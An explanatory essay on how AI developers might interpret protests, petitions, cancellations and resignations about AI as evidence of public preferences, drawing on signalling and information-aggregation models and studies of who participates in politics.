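# Reading protests, boycotts and open letters as evidence about what the public wants from AI

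## What is a protest supposed to reveal, and about whom?

Since 2023 people have protested about artificial intelligence by marching past the offices of AI companies, signing petitions and open letters, cancelling subscriptions, going on strike and resigning. The companies have a reason beyond public relations to study these protests. Their decisions change the lives of many people who never bought anything from them and were never asked what they wanted, and such people rarely volunteer an opinion except by protesting. But protesters care more than most people and may also want different things, so it's unclear how much one can learn from them about what everyone else wants.

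On 21 November 2026, protesters in London marched from near the BBC's headquarters to the prime minister's office in Downing Street. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the march to demand an international treaty that would temporarily stop the training of the most advanced AI models. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at about a thousand, most of them young, as did Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, for the overall figure. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported only hundreds. The United Kingdom has nearly 70 million inhabitants, so even by the higher count, about one resident in 70,000 marched.

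An AI developer can't use the size of the march to work out what the British want, because nobody knows what share of the people who agree with a march turn up to it. Most of the 69,999,000 people who stayed away may not mind, or each marcher may have stood for thousands who agreed but had other plans.

### Four readings of the same crowd

A march can be at least four things, and the size of the crowd matters differently for each.

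A protest can be evidence of preferences. It might indicate, for example, that a thousand people would like AI development to pause and care enough to give up part of a Saturday.

A protest can be evidence about facts that the participants know. *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action* models a society in which each member holds a little private information about whether a policy change would be a good idea. Some members take political action before an election, and voters revise their view of the change according to how many did. Suppose residents marched because their water pressure had dropped since a data centre opened. They would be telling the developer something it might not know, and fifty households reporting it would be better evidence than one.

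A protest can be pressure on a target. At a London march in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Such a demand can have force however few people share it, if ignoring it harms the company through, for example, bad press or trouble with recruitment. The political scientist Lohmann (1993) allowed for this in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, where some extremists act regardless of their own information because they want to influence the leader's decision. The economist Rasmusen added a milder kind of influence, in which a message with no threat and no information may still lead a politician to look into the matter, as the sender hoped.

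A protest can also make a moral claim. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for another London march on 5 December 2026, objected to the taking of copyrighted work to build language models and argued that governments and technology companies should not decide about AI alone. Whether those claims are right doesn't depend on how many people march, so turnout can't test them.

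A developer who wants to know what people want needs the first reading. The second matters because marchers' preferences often rest on factual beliefs, which are easy to mistake for independent evidence. At the November march, a 33-year-old who gave his name as Chris told a reporter for Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* that many experts were warning that AI might reach roughly human level within a year or two and go on to superintelligence. He was repeating what he had heard, as presumably were many of those who protested at Downing Street in September, after an Anthropic researcher had warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. Even if a thousand people repeat that researcher's estimate, it is still only one estimate, and a developer who wants to weigh it should debate it with the researcher.

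The thousand do show that if the risk is anything like 10%, they don't want to run it. Some would drop the demand if someone convinced them that the risk was tiny. Others would keep it because they object to the companies' power or to the loss of their work. A tally of people who want a pause counts both groups together, so it will give bad predictions of how they would react to, say, a convincing safety result.

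The February march shows that people can march under the same slogan while wanting different things from AI. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants the laboratories to stop making language models smarter, but who is otherwise optimistic about AI and thinks the worry about its water use is dumb. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported that data centres and water were among the concerns people at the same march raised most often, and quoted a picture-book illustrator who had spent six hours sewing or painting a flag about AI as theft. The attendance count included all of these people, and such a count is easier to interpret when the march has a narrower demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) joined a San Francisco march in July because its one demand was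 that each major laboratory's chief executive publicly commit to pause if every other major laboratory credibly did so, and would have skipped a march against AI in general.

### Breadth, intensity and the people who stayed at home

Arguments about what a protest means often confuse breadth with intensity. Breadth is the share of a defined population that holds a preference. Intensity is how much a person cares about an outcome, measured by what they would give up for it. A country where 70% of people would mildly like an AI pause could produce a march of the same size as a country where 2% would give up a month's pay for one.

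Every form of action has a participation threshold, a level of intensity above which a person takes part. The size of a march depends on how many people are above that threshold, and on how many of them heard about the march, could get there and thought it might do some good. The count leaves out everyone below the threshold and everyone on the other side. At a march for a pause in AI, for example, it leaves out people who want AI sooner.

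Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, which occurs when the people observed differ from the population in the thing being measured. A bigger crowd doesn't remove it. If a thousand marchers are unrepresentative, ten thousand selected in the same way are too, though they look more convincing.

A policymaker can also learn something from the people who stay at home. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995), the policymaker learns from abstentions as well as from actions for and against the status quo. But to interpret abstentions, the policymaker needs some idea of why people abstained. Some people are indifferent, while others, in Lohmann's 1993 model, stay out but hope to benefit anyway, and an outside observer can't tell the two groups apart.

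### A thousand out of how many?

The denominator for a count of participants is the number of people who could have taken part. A protest about AI has several possible denominators, because a developer's decisions affect several groups. The affected people are those whose lives, work or use of a product the decisions change, whether or not they are customers. All citizens have some stake in a technology that may alter the economy or endanger everyone. Users, and the smaller group who pay, have a stake in how the product behaves. Workers whose jobs change and people who live beside a data centre have a stake even if they have never used the product.

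Suppose that 1,000 people protest, and that all of them belong to one of the groups in the table below. The population figure is approximate, and the figure for AI jobs comes from a British government study that CiudadCCS cited. The other sizes are invented for illustration.

| Population | Size | Share who protested | A natural first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UK residents | 70 million | 1 in 70,000 | A small group feels strongly |
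| Users of one chatbot | 10 million (invented) | 1 in 10,000 | Much the same |
| Paying subscribers | 1 million (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | Worth finding out what upset them |
| People in AI-related jobs | 130,400 | 1 in 130 | Unusual dissent inside an industry |
| Residents near one data centre | 5,000 (invented) | 1 in 5 | A large part of the community objects |

People in AI-related jobs are on the list because a pause would change the work of some of them. They are only some of the workers AI affects. The illustrators at the February march belong to a much larger group, for which the sources give no count.

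The choice of row matters far more than the accuracy of the count, because the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 14,000, while the crowd estimates differ by a factor of about two. Reporters disagreed about whether the November crowd was in the hundreds or about a thousand. Transformer reported that the February crowd was 300 at its peak, or 500 over the whole day including the assembly.

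However, picking whichever row makes the point one wants would be a mistake, because the marchers have to belong to the population they are divided by. For the London march, nobody has published how many subscribed to anything, worked in AI or lived near a data centre. A company would therefore be guessing if it treated the crowd as a thousand angry customers, or as a thousand people who would never have used its product.

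"Could have taken part" also needs care, because the 70 million include infants, people in Shetland and many people who had never heard of the march. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Those people had a good chance of hearing about the November march. If there were 30,000 of them and every marcher came from that list, about one in 30 turned out. An organiser can treat that rate as some evidence of its supporters' commitment, but it gives a developer almost no evidence about the other 69.97 million people.

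### From a hashtag to a resignation

The usual forms of protest differ a great deal in what they cost the person who takes part. From cheapest to costliest, they run roughly like this:

1. Posting a hashtag takes a few seconds.
2. Signing a petition takes a minute and a name that few people will ever look at.
3. Signing an open letter under one's own name puts a reputation behind the words, where colleagues and employers can see it.
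4. Cancelling a subscription means losing the product, less the fee saved.
5. Marching takes most of a day, plus the fare.
6. Striking costs wages for as long as the strike lasts.
7. Resigning costs the job.

The order is an average, and individual cases break it. An engineer who signs a letter against her own employer may risk more than a student who marches. Cancelling is nearly free where a rival's chatbot is just as good, and painful for someone who has built a working day around one of them. The cost to the particular person is what matters, because it sets the participation threshold. (Why a costly act might be more believable than a free one is a question for signalling models.)

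Fewer people generally take part when an action demands more of them. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in September and about a thousand marchers in November, a ratio of at least twenty to one. Differences in how strongly people felt probably explain a good part of that gap, but so do distance from London and the two months in between. The sign-ups also came while the news was full of stories about rogue AI agents and the 10% figure.

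The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between exit and voice provides another way to sort these acts. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines the two as alternative responses to an unsatisfactory relationship. Exit means withdrawing from it, and voice means trying to improve it by communicating. Cancelling and resigning are forms of exit, while hashtags, petitions, letters and marches are forms of voice. A strike is mostly voice, backed by a temporary withdrawal of labour.

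Exit usually comes without a reason, which makes it hard to learn people's preferences from it. A company that sees 5,000 cancellations can't tell whether people disliked its politics, its price or its latest model. Voice comes with a reason, though as the February march showed, the reason on the banner may not be the marcher's own. Exit and voice can go together, as when a researcher resigns and publishes a letter explaining why. Hirschman (1994) saw something similar in the hippies, whose withdrawal from American society was so spectacular that it came close to voice.

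Exit is also open to fewer people. Subscribers can cancel and employees can resign, but an illustrator whose drawings went into a training set has no subscription to cancel, and a family living beside a data centre can leave only by moving house. A developer that watches only its cancellation figures will miss most of the people it affects who aren't customers.

### How far should a march move a developer's opinion?

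The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. An observation that is about equally probable under both should hardly change anyone's mind, however striking it looks on television.

Suppose a developer is torn between two hypotheses about breadth: that 60% of people in Britain want a pause, or that 20% do. The first means 42 million sympathisers and the second 14 million. To fill a march of a thousand, an organiser needs one sympathiser in 42,000 in the first case and one in 14,000 in the second. A competent campaign group could manage either. Say the chance of a march at least that large is 90% if the 60% hypothesis is true, and 75% if the 20% hypothesis is true. (These are made-up figures.) The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. To update, the developer multiplies the odds it held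 beforehand by the ratio:

odds after the march = odds before the march × likelihood ratio

If the developer started at even odds, it ends at 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55% for the 60% hypothesis, so it has learned very little.

A protest can also be evidence of how strongly people feel. One hypothesis is that at least several thousand people in Britain care enough about an AI pause to give up a Saturday for it, and the other is that practically nobody does. A march of a thousand people might have a 90% chance of happening under the first hypothesis and a 1% chance under the second, since it would take an odd accident to gather a thousand people who didn't care. The march would then be 90 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so seeing it would move even odds to 90 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis.

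So a march of a thousand people can be strong evidence that some people are intensely concerned, but weak evidence of how widely others share that concern. The second conclusion depends on the guess that a march would draw a thousand people almost as easily with a small base of support as with a large one. If turnout closely tracked public opinion, the 75% would be much too high, and a march would be much better evidence of how widely the concern is shared.

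## Why might a costly act say more than a free opinion?

Whether a small base of support could fill a march almost as easily as a large one depends on how people's feelings affect whether they attend. Economists have modelled this link using an idea that first became well known from a problem about job applicants.

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an employer could rely on education instead. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so getting y* units raises anyone's pay by 1. That raise is too small to justify the education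 for the less productive workers if y* is above 1, but large enough for the more productive ones if y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer judges every applicant correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

Education tells an employer something about applicants only because it is easier to get for the people the employer is looking for. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would get the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

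Unlike education, a five-hour march takes five hours from everyone, whatever they think. But people differ in how much they want the outcome. Someone who would give up ten hours to get it will find the march worthwhile, while someone who would give up only one will not. That makes a march a costly signal, an act that is believable because people who care little would not think it worth doing. Its opposite is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, such as a survey answer or a one-click signature. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, complained that survey respondents gain nothing by answering truthfully and lose nothing by answering carelessly, and that their answers shift with the wording and order of the questions.

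### Two countries with the same march

In the simplest model of protest, a person takes part if their intensity exceeds c, the cost of the action. Both can be measured in hours. Someone with an intensity of 3 would give up three hours to get what they want, and only people with an intensity above 5 would join a five-hour march.

Imagine two countries where a company is about to release a new AI system. In world A, 60% of people are against it, and they would give up one hour on average to stop it. In world B only 10% are against it, but they would give up 1.56 hours on average. Intensities in both countries follow an exponential distribution, which means that most opponents care a little and a few care a great deal. If b is the breadth of opposition and m is the mean intensity of the opponents, then

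turnout = b × e^(−c/m)

| Cost of the action | Turnout in world A | Turnout in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22% | 5.3% |
| 4 hours | 1.1% | 0.77% |
| 5 hours | 0.40% | 0.41% |

A five-hour march draws about 0.4% of the population in either world. In Britain that would be 280,000 people. Real marches about AI have been far smaller, partly because most people never hear of them, which the model doesn't account for. The likelihood ratio between the two worlds is almost exactly 1, so someone who saw only the march couldn't tell a mild majority from a strong minority. World B has a sixth as many opponents, but their average intensity needs to be only 56% higher to produce the same turnout. This is because marchers come from the far end of the distribution, where a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people there.

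Turnout for a one-hour action, such as an evening meeting, does separate the two worlds, since it is 22% in world A and 5% in world B. An observer who knows the turnout for two actions and how long each one takes can solve for breadth and intensity. In world A, turnout falls by a factor of about 55 between the one-hour and the five-hour action, so intensity is m = 4 / ln 55, or about 1, and breadth is b = 0.22 × e, or about 60%. In world B, turnout falls by a factor of only 13, which gives a higher intensity and a much lower breadth.

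But the observer has to know the costs. In world A, lowering the cost of the march from five hours to four multiplies turnout by about 2.7, and a free coach or a sunny day might lower it by that much. If a developer sees a turnout of 0.4% and correctly believes that mean intensity is 1, but thinks the march cost four hours when it cost five, they will estimate opposition at 22% when it is actually 60%.

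Observing two actions makes the estimate more robust. If the developer thinks the march took five hours when it really took four, but has the correct figure for the meeting, it will estimate that 47% are opposed. That is wrong, but still far from 10%.

In practice, some people also give up more than others to march, such as those who lose a day's pay. The exponential curve is a guess. If 60% of a country objected and every objector was instead willing to give up exactly two hours, they would all come to the evening meeting and none would march.

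### Why would a self-interested person march at all?

The rule that people act when their intensity exceeds the cost is incomplete because of what economists call the free-rider problem. Someone might gladly give up five hours to stop an AI system, but still reason that one more marcher won't stop it and that she'll benefit anyway if the others succeed. If everyone reasoned only this way, nobody would march.

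Lohmann's answer is that a self-interested person should also consider the chance that her own participation tips the decision. Her 1997 essay has a small example. Ten people live under a regime that will fall if at least three of them revolt. Each values its fall at 1, and each has a private cost of revolting, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A person joins if her cost is below some cutoff C. Her joining matters only if exactly two of the other nine join, so someone whose cost is right at the cutoff must face a cost equal to the probability of that happening:

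36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷ = C

The equation's three meaningful solutions are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. The same ten people, with the same grievance and costs, might therefore each have no chance of revolting, a chance of about 3.6% or a chance of about 28%, depending on what they expect of one another. In the last two cases, we can expect some people to act, though none of them is altruistic or overestimates their influence.

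Lohmann conceded that the size of actual crowds is the real challenge to this kind of theory, since one person in a crowd of a million has almost no chance of changing the outcome. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, get around this by assuming that citizens care about each other. As the population grows, one marcher's chance of being decisive shrinks in proportion, but the number of people who would benefit grows in proportion, so the expected good done by each marcher stays about the same. If that is why people march, a developer shouldn't treat a crowd as a set of personal complaints, because some of the marchers may be there mostly on other people's behalf.

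### Which marchers can an observer learn from?

The models from here on are mainly about what protesters know, rather than what they want. In Lohmann's 1993 model, a political leader must decide whether to change a policy, and each citizen has a scrap of private information about whether the change would be a good idea. A company deciding whether to withdraw an AI tutor from schools would be in a similar position if each teacher had watched a few pupils use it. The teachers would behave in four ways:

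- Some want the tutor gone whatever it does for pupils. They protest even if their own pupils are thriving, because a bigger crowd might sway the company.
- Some are just as committed to keeping it. They stay at home even if their pupils are doing badly, and hope that the company will decide in ignorance.
- Some barely mind either way. An afternoon of protest isn't worth it to them, so the company never hears what they saw. Lohmann calls these people rationally apathetic.
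- Some care enough to protest but have an open mind. They turn up if their pupils did badly and stay at home if their pupils did well.

Only the open-minded teachers, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, reveal anything about the tutor by turning up. The leader in the model therefore subtracts the extremists expected at any protest, and changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates exceeds a critical level. Suppose 1,000 teachers march, and the company estimates that 700 of them would join any march against AI in classrooms, which leaves 300 activist moderates. If the company thinks 200 would be enough to show a real problem, it should withdraw the tutor. But if the number of extremists could as easily be 500 or 900, there could be anywhere from 100 to 500 activist moderates, and the company can't conclude much.

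In *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, Lohmann found that protests before a vote can leave people worse informed, because the vote would pool some of what citizens know anyway and the protests can add too much noise.

In Lohmann's 1995 model, people can act for the status quo as well as against it. A rational policymaker knows which side has the stronger incentive to act, expects more noise from that side, and takes this into account when interpreting both turnouts. Unequal incentives therefore don't systematically bias policy towards the more active side. This policy-neutrality result contradicts the common view that groups which are good at organising will generally win.

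A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Five hundred people protest against a data centre and 100 turn out in favour. The company believes that half of all opponents come to such protests, because they live next door, but that only 1% of supporters do, because each gains little. It concludes that there are 1,000 opponents and 10,000 supporters, so the smaller crowd represents the larger group. But if 10% of supporters actually turn out, there are only 1,000 of them and the two sides are equal.

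So the policymaker can be neutral only if it knows beforehand how costly protest is for each side, how much each side has at stake, how many people would act regardless of what they knew, and how much difference people thought they could make. Lohmann's result is a persuasive reply to the view that a loud minority must always mislead a sensible observer. It is less useful to an AI company facing its first large protest, because the company has to guess the participation rates, and any error in that guess carries over into its estimate of what the public wants.

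### When a bigger crowd doesn't help

Pooling many weak clues usually works well. In a poll of a thousand people who are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is almost certainly right. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) proved that protests and petitions can fail where such a poll would succeed. If each citizen's private information is too imprecise, the policymaker can't learn from protests or petitions, however many citizens take part, even if the policymaker's aims differ only slightly from theirs.

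Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, turned the theory into a game, which makes it easier to follow. The game has two jars of 100 balls each. The Gold Jar has 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and the Silver Jar has 40 gold and 60 silver. A computer picks one jar at random. Each of five citizens privately sees one ball from it and can then send the policymaker a fixed message, "Do not choose the Silver Jar." The policymaker sees only the number of messages and must guess which jar the computer picked.

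In the high-conflict version, the policymaker earns $8 for correctly choosing Silver and $1 for correctly choosing Gold. Citizens earn $1 if the policymaker correctly chooses Silver and $18 if it correctly chooses Gold. A wrong choice costs everyone $2. The policymaker should therefore choose Gold only if Gold is at least 77% likely to be correct, while citizens would want Gold chosen if that probability is above 13%.

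Suppose every citizen honestly sends the message only after seeing a gold ball. The policymaker then needs four messages out of five, since four gold balls and one silver are just enough to reach the 77% threshold. A citizen who has seen a silver ball can change the decision only if exactly three of the others send the message. In that case the group has seen three gold balls and two silver, which makes the Gold Jar 60% likely. That's far above her own threshold of 13%, so she should send the message too. Every other citizen with a silver ball can reason the same way, so all five send the message whatever they saw, and the policymaker, expecting this, ignores the count.

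Adding people doesn't solve the problem. With 50 honest citizens, the policymaker would need 27 gold balls. If a citizen with a silver ball could tip the decision, there would be 26 gold balls and 24 silver ones in total. The chance of Gold would then be 69%, so the citizen would still want to send the message. However large the crowd, evidence that is just enough to persuade a reluctant policymaker is more than enough to persuade the citizens.

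Better information does help. If the jars were split 90 to 10, three gold balls out of five would persuade the policymaker. A citizen with a silver ball could then tip the decision only if two of the five balls were gold and three were silver. That would make Gold 10% likely, which is below her 13% threshold, so she would stay silent.

Smaller disagreements also help. In the low-conflict version of the game, the policymaker earns $8 for a correct Gold and $9 for a correct Silver, while the citizens earn $10 and $8 respectively. A citizen who sees a silver ball then does better by keeping quiet, and in theory the crowd can be honest.

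Battaglini and colleagues ran the game with students at New York University and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The paper's totals for the number of participants range from about 780 to 900. Most sessions had five citizens, but three of the online sessions had 50. The researchers called the players "first movers" and "second movers" so that feelings about politicians wouldn't affect how they played.

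Conflict made the citizens less honest, as the theory predicted. Those who saw a silver ball sent the message 12% to 15% of the time when conflict was low and 35% to 40% of the time when it was high. But the messages remained more informative than the theory predicted. Even when conflict was high, those who saw a gold ball sent the message more than 80% of the time, so it was still some evidence of what people had seen.

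The likelihood ratio measures this loss. A message from a perfectly honest citizen would be 1.5 times as probable if the true jar were Gold. At the rates in the five-person student sessions, the ratio was about 1.33 with low conflict and 1.18 with high conflict. A policymaker could still learn something from free messages sent by people with an incentive to exaggerate, but would need several of them to match one honest report. Earlier experiments on cheap talk also found people more truthful than theory predicts. It's unclear how far this applies to politics, where people may care much more about the outcome than these players cared about a few dollars.

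Policymakers in the experiment paid less attention to messages when conflict was high. Online, they also made significantly fewer of the choices a fully informed policymaker would have made, but among the students the difference was too small to be sure of. Policymakers facing 50 citizens did not choose significantly better than those facing five. This fits what the theory implies about crowd size, although the experiment included only one 50-person session for each version of the game.

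Battaglini's theory suggests one solution, which is for people to share what they know before they act. A group that does this has better information than any one member, so it may be willing to stay silent when its evidence points against protesting. In another version of the game, citizens saw all the balls drawn by their group of five, and their messages followed the majority of those balls much more closely. Policymakers with five citizens then made significantly better choices in the online sessions, but the improvement among the students was not significant. Social media can therefore make a real protest either more or less informative. A thousand teachers who have compared notes are each better informed, but if they decide as a block, the company is hearing from far fewer than a thousand independent witnesses.

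### What costs do for a petition

Sending a message in these experiments was free. Ekmekci and Lauermann extended Battaglini's model by giving each citizen a personal cost of taking part, which can be negative for someone who enjoys it. They also added a random number of activists, who take part regardless of what they know. They call this an informal election, a category that includes protests, petitions, polls and nonbinding shareholder votes. In a formal election, a rule fixed beforehand turns the count into a decision, while in an informal one, someone looks at the turnout and decides how to interpret it.

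In their model, teachers whose pupils did badly with the AI tutor will accept a greater burden to protest than teachers whose pupils did well. Teachers who find protest very easy come regardless, and those who find it very hard never come. The teachers in between come only if they have seen harm, so only they make turnout depend on whether the tutor is harmful. If protest were no burden to anyone and teachers were much readier than the company to withdraw the tutor, nearly all the teachers would join and the company would learn almost nothing. The burden makes turnout credible by keeping some teachers away unless they have seen harm. In ordinary binding elections, by contrast, the burden of voting just reduces turnout and loses information.

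Ekmekci and Lauermann measure a protest's informativeness by the difference in expected turnout between a harmful tutor and a harmless one, divided by the standard deviation of the number of activists. Suppose the company expects 12,000 protesters if the tutor is harmful and 10,000 if it is harmless, and 12,000 come. If the standard deviation is 1,000, informativeness is 2, and that turnout is 7.4 times as probable if the tutor is harmful as if it is harmless. If the standard deviation is 10,000, informativeness is 0.2, and the same turnout is only 1.02 times as probable.

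In the model, eagerness to protest can hurt a protester's credibility. People with weak evidence but a great deal at stake will march whatever that evidence shows. Somebody who thinks an AI system might kill everyone has about as much at stake as a person can have. Their presence at a march is good evidence of what they want, but a company can't infer from it that the technical evidence has become more alarming, because they would probably have come anyway.

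Another concerns the "burden of proof", the paper's term for the amount of evidence needed to change the policymaker's mind. If the burden is too heavy, people with useful information expect to be ignored and stay at home. The crowd is then made up of people who would have come regardless, so the policymaker has good reason to ignore it. A little more noise, or slightly weaker private information, can turn a fairly informative protest into a completely uninformative one. A company with a reputation for never listening may therefore learn less from protests than one that sometimes changes course.

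Protests also tend to be one-sided. There are often large protests against new airports and motorways but hardly ever any in favour of them. In the model, this can happen even when both sides have something to report. If the policymaker pays less attention to one side's turnout, fewer people on that side bother to come, so the policymaker pays even less attention to it, until that side stops protesting. The lack of marches for faster AI development therefore doesn't show that nobody wants it.

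### What does each marcher expect of the others?

What a protest means can also depend on what everyone expects. *Trust, Coordination, and The Industrial Organization of Political Activism* (Battaglini and Bénabou, 2003) notes that between 1960 and 1985 strikes cost an average of 37 working days per thousand workers in Germany, 428 in France and 1,180 in Italy. Italian workers probably didn't have 30 times as many grievances as German workers. In the paper's model, a government that responds only when several groups act together encourages each group to act on weak evidence, because the others will seem to confirm its claim. If a single group's protest is enough, that group has to be more careful, because the others' silence counts against its claim. For some levels of disagreement, either pattern can persist. A strike in a country where strikes are rare may therefore be stronger evidence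 of a serious grievance than the same strike where they are routine.

Individual marchers form expectations about each other too, and theorists have disagreed about the effect. Someone who expects a large crowd might stay at home because the march can succeed without her, in which case economists call the decisions to take part strategic substitutes. Or she might be more willing to go because a large crowd is safer, more enjoyable and more likely to succeed, which would make the decisions strategic complements.

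Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2017), a study of Hong Kong's annual 1 July democracy march. A week before the march, they asked more than 1,200 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow students they thought would go, with rewards for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their fellow students really planned to go. Afterwards, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

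The students treated each other's attendance as a substitute for their own. Those who had guessed too low raised their estimate of turnout when they learned the true figure and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and became more likely to march. Among students who received no information, those who expected a bigger turnout were also less likely to go.

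Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, differences between the students are unlikely to explain the result. The students also probably weren't just learning how popular the cause was, since a higher figure should then have been more encouraging. The main weaknesses are that the students reported their own attendance and all came from one university. Cantoni and colleagues did check, using a survey method that hides individual answers, that students were willing to be truthful about sensitive political opinions.

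Expectations about turnout can therefore shift the threshold for taking part without any change in what people want. In world A, if expecting a big crowd made a march feel as if it took an hour more, turnout would fall by almost two-thirds. For smaller movements, expecting others to come may raise turnout instead. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, that expectation makes people more willing to join when a protest is too uninformative to sway anyone, but less willing once it would probably succeed without any one person. The September news that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign might have persuaded some supporters that the November march could do without them, or reassured others that they wouldn't be marching alone.

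## Who takes part, and how far are they from everyone else?

Lohmann's ideal policymaker can correct for uneven turnout because they know how much more likely some people are to act than others. A real developer would have to find this out. Political scientists have measured these differences for donations, public meetings, petitions and messages to politicians, but hardly at all for protests about AI, so most of the evidence comes from other issues.

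### Why do most people stay out of politics?

Political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady gave the best-known answer in *Voice and Equality* (1995). They screened about 15,000 Americans by telephone and then interviewed 2,517 of them at length. They concluded that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. Those who can't are short of money, free time or civic skills, such as running a meeting or writing a persuasive letter. People mostly learn these skills in jobs, organisations and churches.

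Income mattered much more for some activities than for others. Among people with family incomes of at least $75,000, 56% had given money to a campaign, compared with 6% of those below $15,000. For contacting an official the figures were 50% and 25%, and for protesting they were 7% and 3%. The richer group in this sample was about twice as likely to protest as the poorer group, even though protest has a reputation as a tool for people with no other means of influence.

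Recruitment tends to widen the gap. In *Prospecting for Participants* (1999), the same three researchers found that people who recruit others into politics look for those likely to say yes, who usually have money, education and a record of taking part.

An income gap matters to a developer only if richer and poorer people want different things. Verba and colleagues found that they at least raise different subjects. When poorer people did contact officials, they were more likely than richer people to bring up basic needs such as housing, health and jobs.

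### Who speaks at a public meeting?

Surveys of activists rely on people to report their own activism, and people exaggerate. Meeting records avoid that problem. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings about new housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They found 3,123 members of the public who had spoken and matched 83% of them to the voter file, a public record of registered voters.

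In a similar but much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used AI models to transcribe more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 Californian cities, and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in any given year.

| | Boston-area speakers | Other registered voters | California speakers | Other registered voters |
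|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| Democrats | 32% | 32% | 54% | 48% |
| White, non-Hispanic | no data | no data | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 78% (one town) | 61% (all residents) | 74% | 70% |

Most of these gaps are modest. The largest in California is racial, at 16 percentage points. For comparison, white Americans' share of voters in 2022 was about 7 points higher than their share of eligible citizens. Martin and Venugopal conclude that, on this measure, people who speak at council meetings are more like campaign donors than like voters.

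The speakers differed from the public much more in opinion than in age. In 2010, Massachusetts held a referendum on repealing a law that lets developers bypass local zoning in towns with too little affordable housing. In the Boston-area towns, 56% of voters chose to keep the law. At the meetings a few years later, 63% of comments opposed the housing under discussion, 15% supported it and the rest were neutral. Even in Cambridge, where 80% had voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments were favourable.

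If the referendum is a fair guide to what people thought of the projects, then opponents commented about 5.5 times as readily as supporters:

(63 / 44) ÷ (14.6 / 56) ≈ 5.5

The housing comparison may not be a fair guide, because someone can vote for affordable housing across the state and sincerely object to forty flats at the end of her own road. Some of the gap between the votes and the objections would then come from what people were asked rather than who was asked.

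The speakers' age and sex don't explain the gap. Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among those who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted opposition. Adjusting the group to match the town's mix of ages and sexes would still leave mostly objectors. Einstein and colleagues attribute the imbalance to incentives. The burdens of a new building fall on a few neighbours, while the benefits spread thinly over a whole region, and some of the people who would gain most don't live there yet. Similarly, when a company withdraws a popular chatbot, a few heavy users each lose a lot, so we should expect them to object loudly whatever other users think.

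### Petitions draw more people, but to what?

Signing a petition takes a minute, so signers might be more like everyone else. Sex is one of the few characteristics of signers on which there is large-scale evidence. *Gender and Political Mobilization Online*, a Harvard study of 3.9 million people who signed online petitions in 132 countries, found that women signed more than expected but started fewer petitions than men.

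It matters whether people start petitions or only sign them, because signers can only choose among demands that someone else has written. *Postmaterialist Particularism* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2017) examined what online petitions about policy ask for. Money is no obstacle to starting one, yet the petitions favoured narrow proposals over broad ones, and postmaterialist causes (roughly, those about values and quality of life) over redistribution, which hardly came up.

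Their study describes the petitions rather than the people who signed them, so it can't show whether the signers cared less about redistribution than other people did. But it suggests that counting AI petitions by subject could be misleading. A country could have dozens of petitions about particular products and none about how to share the profits from automation, even if most people there cared more about the profits.

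### What happens to decision makers who listen to the people they hear from?

Politicians hear from constituents all the time, and their jobs depend on knowing what voters want. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) tested how well politicians know this. In 2012 and 2014, the researchers collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures. The politicians estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." The researchers compared these estimates with large opinion surveys, which used almost exactly the same wording in 2014.

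The politicians knew which districts were more liberal than others, but they thought nearly all the districts were more conservative than they were. On average, they guessed that 48% of people supported background checks on all gun sales, when 84% did. Republicans guessed 42% and Democrats 53%, both too low, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. They were closer on same-sex marriage, guessing 50% on average when actual support was 57%.

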